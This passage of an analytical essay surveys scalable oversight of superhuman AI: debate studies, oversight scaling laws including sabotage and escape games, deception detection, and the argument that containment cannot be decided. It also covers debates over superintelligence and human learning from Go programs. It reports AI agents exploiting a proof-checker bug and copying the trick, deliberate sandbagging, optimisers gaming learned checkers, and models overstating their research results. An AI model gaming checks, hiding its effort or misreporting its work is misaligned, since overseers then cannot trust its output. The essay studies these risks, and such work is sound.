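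When the researchers made the AIs more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate with debate and less accurate with consultancy. This is encouraging, because a superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive. But the judges mainly lacked information that a single quotation could supply. People who can read the whole story answer about 89% of such questions correctly. A superintelligence's judges might have all the relevant documents and still be unable to tell what follows from them.

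In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) came closer to this situation. Their AI judges could see a whole programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's answer to it. In some trials, the stronger model only defended its answer. In others, another instance of that model, acting as a critic, also said whether the answer was right.

The critic raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Rebuttals after the critic's first statement added almost nothing.

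In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Hearing both sides can therefore make a judge less careful. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the judge's correct verdicts in one of these pairings, they found that the judge had done its own checking in at least 67% of those reached without a critic, but in no more than 31% of those reached with one.

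People may make better use of debate than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while weaker AI judges did not benefit. The human improvement was statistically significant, but people were still wrong more than 40% of the time.

### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker AI overseers do against stronger opponents in four games. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated E₁ beats a player rated E₂ with probability

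1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

A player 400 points ahead therefore wins ten games out of eleven. Each model had a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers to those of other models, and separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in each game. The researchers then estimated the overseers' chance of success against an opponent whose general rating was 400 points higher:

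| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge in a debate would be right half the time by guessing, so debate's much better result isn't directly comparable with the others. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

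These estimates assume that the overseers use the best available number of intermediate steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to skill on each side of the game. An overseer facing an opponent 800 points stronger in general ability is 400 points behind in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the overseer at each step is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time, so the chance that all four succeed is 33%. With eight steps of 100 points, the chance that all succeed falls to 27%, because there are more chances to fail.

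The outlook for oversight depends on whether greater intelligence helps the overseer or the opponent more. It helped the overseer more in three of the four games, but in Backdoor Code it helped the saboteur more, mainly because stronger models were better at writing sabotage that worked, not at hiding it. Extra intelligence may also stop helping at some point, as it does in tic-tac-toe. All four games are simple, and the researchers told the models to play the villain. The results show that oversight can get harder as the gap in intelligence grows, but they are not good estimates of how often people could control a superintelligence.

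Formal checks may make the judge's ability matter less. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested AI judges on records of deceptive behaviour by other AI systems. The judges became less accurate as the deceiver became more capable, and asking them to reason step by step did not reliably help. But a small judge did well at detecting deception by a model ten times its size when the judge only had to extract simple facts and a logic program worked out what followed from them. This method works only if the record contains the facts that expose the deception.

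### No test works for every program

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), the computer scientist Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program could reliably determine whether a superintelligence will harm people. The argument builds on the impossibility of a general test for whether programs stop:

1. Suppose that a checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
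2. Take any program T that only performs calculations, and write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T stops.
3. The new program is harmful if and only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. No program can reveal this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises this. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it and others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

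Both results are correct, but they rule out only a test that works on every program. People can instead require an AI to produce work they can test, and reject everything else. For example, they might accept a program only if it comes with a proof that it will never delete a file, and a simple checker could verify the proof. They would reject some harmless programs whose authors could not supply a proof, but this may be acceptable.

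The reply works better for an AI's products than for the AI itself. Nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network will never harm anyone, partly because harm has no mathematical definition. People would have to test such a system's decisions one at a time.

### Decisions without a quick test

The debate about holidays ended with a fact the judge could look up, how long it takes to get a passport. A debate about a land tax with benefits thirty years away might end with a claim about how landowners will respond, which nobody can look up. Debaters can expose miscalculations and misleading quotations, but they can't supply facts that neither of them has.

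A government could try the tax in a few towns first. This would show its early effects, but the later ones would still take decades to appear. Other decisions, such as whether to release an organism that spreads by itself, allow no real trial. If people can judge such a decision only by its results, they may not find out it was wrong until they can no longer reverse it.

Most of the successful experiments concern questions with known answers, and Elasky and colleagues say they have not shown that debate works on other questions. The same limit applies to AI agents that do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce faults such as deception in AI models, and the best of their methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. But public benchmarks already measured these faults.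 The paper contrasts this work with harder tasks, where people have to judge the results themselves and may miss errors.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that real-world results are the only measure of success that an AI cannot game. Because these results are rare and slow to arrive, the paper proposes training a model to predict them and checking its predictions against what happens. This could work well for decisions whose results arrive within weeks. For the land tax, people would have to wait thirty years to learn whether the predictions were right.

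### Systems that game the test

A test that works well on ordinary answers may fail when a powerful system searches for answers that pass it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* demonstrates this by having a checker choose the best of many candidate solutions. When the checker ran the solutions, the true quality of its choice kept rising with the number of candidates, up to a score of 0.83. When the checker was a trained model that estimated quality, true quality peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the model's own scores kept rising. More candidates make it more likely that one has a fault the checker scores as a strength, and a superintelligence could search through far more than 2,048.

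Genewein and colleagues call the general difficulty the evaluation problem. Nobody knows how to build tests that measure general ability beyond the human level, keep up with rapid progress and ensure safety. People could no longer compare an AI's answers with their own, or not fast enough.

In one experiment, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it pass without solving the original problem, and other agents copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and started a boycott. The researchers who ran the experiment think these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it, which suggests that AI systems could help with oversight. But people would then have to make sure that the AI overseers did not join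 in the cheating.

A system can also hold back good work, and checking its answers may not reveal this. Multiplication can confirm the factors an AI gives for a number, but if the AI says it could not find any, multiplication can't show whether it tried. People could look for signs of holding back by comparing the AI's results on many similar tasks, but they can't do this for a one-off decision.

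### What people would still have to understand

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) that nobody can properly justify releasing an advanced AI system without sufficient understanding. They want decision-makers to show that they can explain the case for the system's safety, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and to record which parts they do not understand. They have applied the method to a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried the proposed tests on decision-makers.

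This conflicts with checking less than it seems to, because people who rely on a check need to understand the check. The colour-blind person never sees the colours, but has to know why the coin toss matters and be sure that the friend can't see the balls being swapped.

*Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recommends that AI systems state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a computer can check, but warns that a valid proof may rest on false premises or answer the wrong question. In one attempt to translate an AI's mathematical proof into Lean, an automated system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Even a valid proof might not settle a practical decision. For example, an AI might prove that a dam will withstand any flood up to a certain size. Engineers could accept the proof without following it, but they would still have to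 know whether larger floods are likely and whether the proof's assumptions about the rock fit the actual site.

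## The case that superintelligence is incoherent or unlikely

People need ways to check a superintelligence's decisions only if such a system can exist and somebody builds one. Some critics think the concept is too confused to describe anything real. Others think it is clear enough but expect no superintelligence, or none for a long time. Evidence of AI progress can rebut the second view but not the first, which is an objection to the concept itself.

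### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. Nobody has a measure that ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

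Kelly expects AI to bring hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. He thinks none will be better at everything, because designers face trade-offs, and a mind that does many jobs will do each less well than a specialist. He compares AI with physical machines. After 200 years of industry, some lift more than people and others move faster or cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

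The trade-off argument applies only if the generalist and the specialist have the same resources. A modern phone calculates faster than a 1970s pocket calculator and takes better pictures than the first digital cameras, because it has far more computing power than either. An AI system can also use specialised programs as tools, so it doesn't need to be good at chess if it can run a chess program.

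*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), answers Kelly's argument about dimensions with an example from baseball. A centre fielder needs separate skills in running, throwing and hitting. Every centre fielder in the major leagues is better than the post's author at all three, so we can say they are better players without deciding how much each skill counts. An AI could likewise be more intelligent than people by being better in every dimension.

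One reader of the post objected that there is no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence, whereas everybody knows which skills a centre fielder needs. The longer the list, the less likely an AI is to beat people at everything on it. If an AI had a 99% chance of beating people at any given ability, and the abilities were independent, it would have an 82% chance of beating them at all of 20 abilities, but only a 37% chance at all of 100. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it requires superiority in "virtually all" domains, which allows a few exceptions.

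### The meaning of "human level"

To say that an AI is better than people, we also need a standard for what people can do. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human level" is no such standard. People differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks to compare them on. He therefore defines how general a system is only relative to a particular mix of tasks. In simplified form,

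G(A) = Σ p(t) S(A, t),

where t is a task, p(t) is the probability that it comes up, and S(A, t) is the score of system A on that task with a fixed budget of time and computing power. The sign Σ means that we add up the results for all the tasks.

Whether a system or a person scores higher overall can depend on the mix of tasks. Suppose a system scores 90% at mathematics and 40% at negotiation, while a person scores 60% and 70%. If 80% of the tasks are mathematics and 20% are negotiation, the system averages 80% and the person 62%. If those proportions are reversed, the system averages 50% and the person 68%.

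Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the tasks can make a system no longer count as generally intelligent. This can happen if the system only just meets the required standard, or if every task changes slightly in a way that makes the system fail. But if the system clears the standard by ten percentage points and the change replaces only 1% of the tasks, its average score can fall by at most one point, so it still qualifies.

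A superintelligence would by definition far outperform people. If it beats them at both mathematics and negotiation, it is ahead whatever mix of the two is tested. The vagueness of "human level" therefore makes it hard to say when an AI reaches that level, but matters much less for an AI far above it. Genewein and colleagues also set a more definite standard than "human level", tens of thousands of experts with the technology of 2010, although nobody could run the comparison.

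Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as seeing and walking, which feel easy but are hard for computers. People find chess hard and are bad at it. Even Magnus Carlsen is good only by human standards, since a program on an ordinary computer can play far better. In their view, people think of themselves as general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

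Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that the brain is general in the sense that, like a Turing machine, it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This resembles Deutsch's argument. Goldfeder and colleagues reply, much as Deutsch's critics do, that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

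Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose a program has seen two zeros and must guess the next digit, which is either zero or one. If all sequences are equally likely, 000 is as likely as 001, so every method of guessing is right half the time. A method can do better only by assuming that some sequences are more likely than others, and an assumption that helps with some problems hurts with others.

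The theorem is correct, but like Yampolskiy's argument from compression, it gives patternless cases the same weight as all others. The problems people care about come from a world with regularities, and a method that exploits common regularities can do well on many of those problems.

The argument about Carlsen makes superintelligence easier to believe in. If the best human player is poor at chess by any objective standard, chess skill can go far beyond the human level, and the same may be true of other skills that evolution had no reason to perfect. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with that of building a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do. Anyone who worries about superintelligence would worry about that system too.

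### The Legg–Hutter measure

The best-known attempt to put all agents on one scale is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They compared many definitions of intelligence by psychologists and extracted a common idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

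The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one example.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
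- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- Σ means that we add up the weighted rewards over all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, but gives 58 for the fifth. 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test, even though it fits the data as well as 10 does.

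Suppose the formula covered only three environments. One rewards the agent for always pressing the same button and has a complexity of 3 bits. Another rewards it for alternating between two buttons and has 5 bits. The third is chess, with 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A simple learner that earns 0.9, 0.8 and 0 scores 0.9/8 + 0.8/32, or about 0.14. A perfect chess program that earns nothing in the first two environments scores 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The real complexities would be much larger, but Legg and Hutter also rank Deep Blue below a basic program that only keeps statistics on which actions have earned rewards.

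The measure addresses Kelly's point that there are many abilities by combining them into one score. It also avoids the "no free lunch" theorem, because it doesn't weight all problems equally. People may score poorly on it, though. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how people would score in complex environments, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

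### Problems with the measure

Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that produces a certain result, we would have to know what every shorter program does, including whether it ever stops. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) investigated whether the measure could still serve as a practical test even though it is computable only in the limit.

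This is a weakness in a test but not necessarily in a definition. *Universal Intelligence* compares the measure to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires the sequence to have no pattern. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, but the definition is still clear, and statisticians use it to design tests that catch many patterns.

The dependence on a reference machine is more damaging. The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the machine, or programming language, that runs it. Switching machines changes K by at most the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Such a change hardly matters when compressing a very long file, but K is an exponent in the formula for Υ, so a change of only 20 bits can alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

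Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Hutter co-invented the measure and devised AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score. Some reference machines give one strange environment such a short program that it gets 99.9% of the total weight. In this environment, an agent that does nothing on its first move gets the full reward, and any other agent gets nothing ever again. An agent that always does nothing then scores at least 0.999, while a version of AIXI designed for an ordinary machine scores at most 0.001 if it acts on its first move.

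More generally, Leike and Hutter prove that any behaviour a program can produce will score arbitrarily close to the top of the scale under some reference machine. They call the measure "entirely subjective". This also weakens the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent, because it is the best only relative to the machine used to define it.

Leike and Hutter concede that such a machine is unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require that a natural machine and some ordinary machine can imitate each other with short programs, but then we would have to choose the ordinary machine. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, although it may matter in practice.

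Another complaint is that the measure averages over environments nobody cares about. It gives the most weight to tiny abstract ones, like the game with two buttons, and an agent could do well in these while knowing nothing about medicine or politics. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees, and somebody would have to choose the tasks.

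In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that this choice depends on values. They compare intelligence to health, since both terms imply a judgement about what is desirable, and they criticise universal measures for appearing neutral. They are right, but the comparison also shows that a value-laden concept can be useful. Doctors disagree about exactly what health is, yet they can tell that a marathon runner is healthier than somebody in intensive care.

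These problems rule out giving every agent a single neutral intelligence score, but we can still compare two agents when one scores higher under every weighting anyone would seriously propose.

### Abilities that decide conflicts

Somebody who fears losing a conflict with an AI needs to know whether it would be better at whatever decides the conflict, such as planning, persuasion or hacking, and doesn't need a complete scale of intelligence to judge that. For example, a squirrel's memory for where it buried its acorns doesn't help it when people cut down the forest.

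In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that nobody has shown general intelligence to be valuable over evolutionary time. Klotz gives the example of horseshoe crabs, which have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as our species. By that standard they are more successful than people, but their long history would not help them stop people from building a harbour where they breed.

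Kelly's picture of varied minds gives people some hope in a conflict with an AI. An AI that is brilliant at persuasion but poor at planning might fail, and people might keep an advantage in something the AI needs, such as physical work. This depends on which abilities the AI lacks, since being better at recognising smells, for example, would be little help to people.

Making decisions that people can't understand requires even less of an AI than beating them in a conflict. A system that is superhuman only at drug design could recommend a drug for reasons no chemist can follow. Kelly himself expects the "alienness" of artificial minds to be their chief asset, and his list of possible minds includes one whose logic people cannot understand. If he is right, people could face many narrow systems whose decisions they don't understand instead of one general system.

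### Arguments against an intelligence explosion

Even if superintelligence is a sound concept, it may never be built. Many people who expect it soon rely on some version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that those who claim AI systems will improve themselves and soon be "orders of magnitude more intelligent" than a typical person have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth.

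A small change in those assumptions has a large effect. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes a year. If the improved AI makes each further doubling take half as long as the one before, ten doublings take just under two years. If each doubling instead takes 20% longer, because the easy improvements are gone, ten doublings take 26 years. Genewein and colleagues point out that growth of the first kind would become infinite in a finite time if it continued, which is physically impossible. They expect the growth to level off eventually, but nobody knows at what point.

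François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave several reasons to expect intelligence to grow slowly in his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence is specialised for a particular body and environment, so a brain alone can't become generally intelligent. He also argued that most human abilities depend on books, tools and institutions rather than individual brains. Finally, he argued that science already improves itself, since researchers use earlier discoveries to make new ones, but its progress has been roughly steady despite exponential growth in the number of researchers and their resources.

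Chollet's second reason is weaker for AI than for a single clever person, since AI systems could have these advantages from the start. His comparison with science is more serious, because it suggests that the same extra effort brings smaller and smaller gains.

Thorstad makes a similar argument from the history of computing. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Thorstad also argues that a process can go only as fast as its slowest essential part. If researchers spend ten days of a 100-day project waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can't make the project more than ten times faster.

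He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in fields such as chess and weather forecasting. But whether an improvement counts as linear depends on the scale. Every 400 Elo points multiply a chess player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is also an exponential rise in those odds. This is a problem for the other side too, because if intelligence has no natural scale, it is unclear what "orders of magnitude more intelligent" means.

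Genewein and colleagues reply to the argument that research gets harder. Training 18 times as many human researchers takes many years, while running 18 times as many copies of an AI researcher takes only more computing power. They estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together, these changes multiply the effective supply of computing power by about ten a year, so an 18-fold increase would take about 15 months. But the copies would still have to wait for their experiments.

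Superintelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion either. If ten doublings are enough to produce it, they will do so whether they take two years or 26. Thorstad's argument is a reason to expect superintelligence to take longer, but not to expect that AI will stop near the human level.

Existing systems could also achieve a lot without further breakthroughs if they were run in large numbers. If the cost of running a given AI system falls by a factor of four each year, which is a conservative assumption, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $240,000 in six years. Genewein and colleagues think that millions of human-level systems working together might amount to a superintelligence, though they don't know which kinds of problems this would work for.

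### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals and banks may be just as slow to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous.

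Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly exceed human ability in most tasks that matter. They think that in some areas the uncertainty of events limits how well anyone can perform, and that trained people are already close to that limit. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

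The forecasting tournaments are consistent with this prediction so far, but it is too early to say whether AI will stay level with expert forecasters.

The argument about slow adoption is convincing for hospitals but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. It also assumes that people decide where AI gets used, but a system acting against its developers' wishes wouldn't wait for an organisation to adopt it.

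If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI could still make decisions that humans can't comprehend, but those decisions would spread slowly. For example, a hospital that takes ten years to adopt an AI's treatment plans would have that time to test them and work out why they succeed.

### Possible bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues list obstacles that might slow or stop progress from human-level AI to superintelligence. Apart from the abstraction barrier, which limits the concepts an AI can form, they are:

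| Bottleneck | How it could slow progress | What could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers may run out of good new text for training this decade | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Resources | Investment, chips and energy may not keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, and more efficient systems |
| Method | Large neural networks may never reach human-level general intelligence | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
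| Harder research | Each advance may take more effort than the last | Large numbers of AI researchers |
| Evaluation | Nobody knows how to test general ability far above the human level | AI systems that help to build and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition may lead governments to limit AI | Competition between companies and between countries would work against it |

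Lack of data may not be the most serious obstacle, though it has attracted the most public attention. Naively training an AI on its own output over and over can make it worse. But the program AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely from games it played against itself, which worked because the rules determine who wins. Developers can do something similar wherever a computer can check the answers, as it can with proofs and much software. This doesn't help much where a computer can't easily check the answer, as with advice on a land tax.

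The difficulty of evaluating AI therefore limits progress as well as oversight. If developers can't tell whether a new system gives better political advice than the last one, they will struggle to train it to improve. AI might then become far superhuman in fields where answers are easy to check but stay closer to the human level where they are hardest to check.

Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know which of these obstacles will matter. They treat the importance of each as an open research question.

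### The abstraction barrier

The abstraction barrier is the bottleneck most relevant to human comprehension. Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, argues that AI systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. They learn concepts such as force and cause from people who worked them out through observation and experiment. They can recombine these concepts in new ways, but on this view they can't get beyond them by computation alone.

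Genewein and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which a modern AI is trained on as much text as today's models receive, but the text contains only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the AI would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation.

If the barrier is real, an AI's decisions would use only concepts that people already have. People would not face the situation McGinn and Chomsky describe, in which an explanation requires a concept that no human mind can form. A superhuman AI would owe its advantage to speed and memory, and people could in principle follow its reasons.

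Even if people could understand a superintelligent AI's decisions in principle, they might be unable to follow them in practice. A policy that depends on 10,000 small considerations is hard to grasp even if each one is familiar. The line between recombining old concepts and forming new ones is also unclear. Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity, so anyone who knows what mass and velocity are can learn it. An AI could build new concepts in the same way, each from earlier ones, until a person would need years to learn all the concepts behind the latest one.

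AlphaGo Zero is a partial counterexample, because it learned Go without human games and so didn't inherit its strategic ideas from people. But it had the exact rules and could play millions of games against itself. In science, an AI would have to form concepts from raw measurements and test them in experiments, some of which nobody can speed up. Genewein and colleagues therefore think the barrier might slow progress to the pace of experimental science. They add that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if each system stayed near human level.

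### The record by late 2026

Mathematics is the clearest evidence against the idea that AI will stop at the human level. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859. Genewein and colleagues list other results from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in a single batch.

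These results badly weaken Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence might already be close to the maximum. They also count against the strictest versions of the argument from specialisation, since much of this work was done by general-purpose language models that also write software and answer medical questions. They are weaker evidence against the abstraction barrier, because people had already stated these problems in human concepts, and an AI could perhaps solve them by combining known ideas better than any person had.

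The Epoch Capabilities Index is relevant to the objections to a single scale of intelligence. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score for each model, which the research group Epoch AI can do only because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Human abilities show a similar pattern, which psychologists summarise in a single number, the g-factor. AI ability may therefore have many dimensions and still improve in most of them together. But the index covers only abilities that have benchmarks, so it can't show that AI is improving at everything that matters.

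According to Epoch, the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch reported in its brief of November 11, 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. This is evidence against a plateau, but not evidence that intelligence is growing exponentially. The index has no natural unit, so a rise from 160 to 174 may not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 146 to 160.

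Another Epoch result supports the sceptics. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

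This is a single task, and newer models may do better on others. But an intelligence explosion depends on this kind of work. The failure is consistent with Thorstad's view that improving AI is harder than defenders of the explosion assume, and the abstraction barrier remains possible. It also fits the difference between fields where results are easy to check and fields where they aren't. A computer can check a proof without experiments, while researchers have to train models with a new training method to learn whether it works.

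Forecasters disagree about how much AI's progress in mathematics implies for other fields. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason for the change was the speed of AI's progress in mathematics.

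The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in a debate that Patel published later that month. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Patel will be right only if the success in mathematics carries over quickly to work that depends on slow experiments and uncertain judgements, and Epoch's test gives some reason to doubt that it will. But a 20% chance within about two years is high for an event that sceptics such as Kelly considered remote, and Erdil's median is only fourteen years away.

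## What people have understood of superhuman systems so far

Nobody knows whether or when a general superintelligence will exist, but some systems are already superhuman in a single domain. Chess programs have beaten the best people for almost thirty years and Go programs for ten, and in 2026 mathematicians began to receive major proofs found by AI. Experts in all three fields have tried to learn from these systems.

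### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game resembled a familiar kind of move but was further from the edge of the board than usual. One participant in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that a commentator on the live broadcast put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, because he assumed somebody had entered the move wrongly. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play the move at one in 10,000.

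Move 37 became shorthand for decisions beyond human understanding. Li uses it as the main example of a strategy that people can check but never know. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls it a "single creative play" that showed AI was ready for real scientific problems.

Later analysis makes the move much less mysterious. David Wu is the main developer of KataGo, a free Go program stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. He wrote in the same online discussion that, according to modern programs, the move hardly changed Lee's chances, Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options about as good. A recent version of KataGo gives the move a probability of about 25% before it calculates any continuations.

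Yampolskiy's measure of surprise gives 13.3 bits to a one-in-10,000 move and two bits to a 25% move. The one-in-10,000 figure is an estimate about human players and the 25% figure is a program's first guess at a good move, so they measure slightly different things. Still, much of the surprise in 2016 seems to have come from what people were used to.

Wu doubts that anybody can usefully explain the move in words, though. The lines of play that follow are simple, but it is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will help over the next 50 to 100 moves, and he thinks neither people nor programs can settle that by calculation alone. Professionals who would consider such a move today have mostly trained their intuition by practising with the programs. They can use the idea in other games and criticise move 37 as one good option among several, but they can explain it only loosely. Move 37 is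 much more like the chess program's quiet pawn move than the queen sacrifice.

### Professional Go before and after the programs

One move is little evidence of how much players have learned overall. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to score more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For example, a professional's move scores 97 out of 100 if it would win 52% of the time and KataGo's preferred move would win 55%. Scores barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory and rose clearly afterwards.

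Novel moves improved more than ordinary ones. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. Before superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Ordinary moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the gap shrank to about 0.09.

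Professional Go players have learned something from AI that they can apply in new positions, rather than only memorising the programs' moves. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by reproducing moves that AI suggests. But when Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players also replied better to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.

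The study has two main weaknesses. KataGo did the scoring, so a player who had copied KataGo's misjudgements would also score well. The timing alone also can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps with the second problem. Go players in the South Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. The review also cites research in which younger players gained considerably more than older ones, and the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

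Human strength at go levelled off far below that of the machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a human 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600.

Amateurs have learned less than professionals. One amateur in the discussion of move 37 wrote that some opening variations had disappeared from amateur games because "we have been told they are now bad". Amateurs who avoid these variations rely on what they have been told because they lack the skill to see what is wrong with the moves.

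### A match with a handicap

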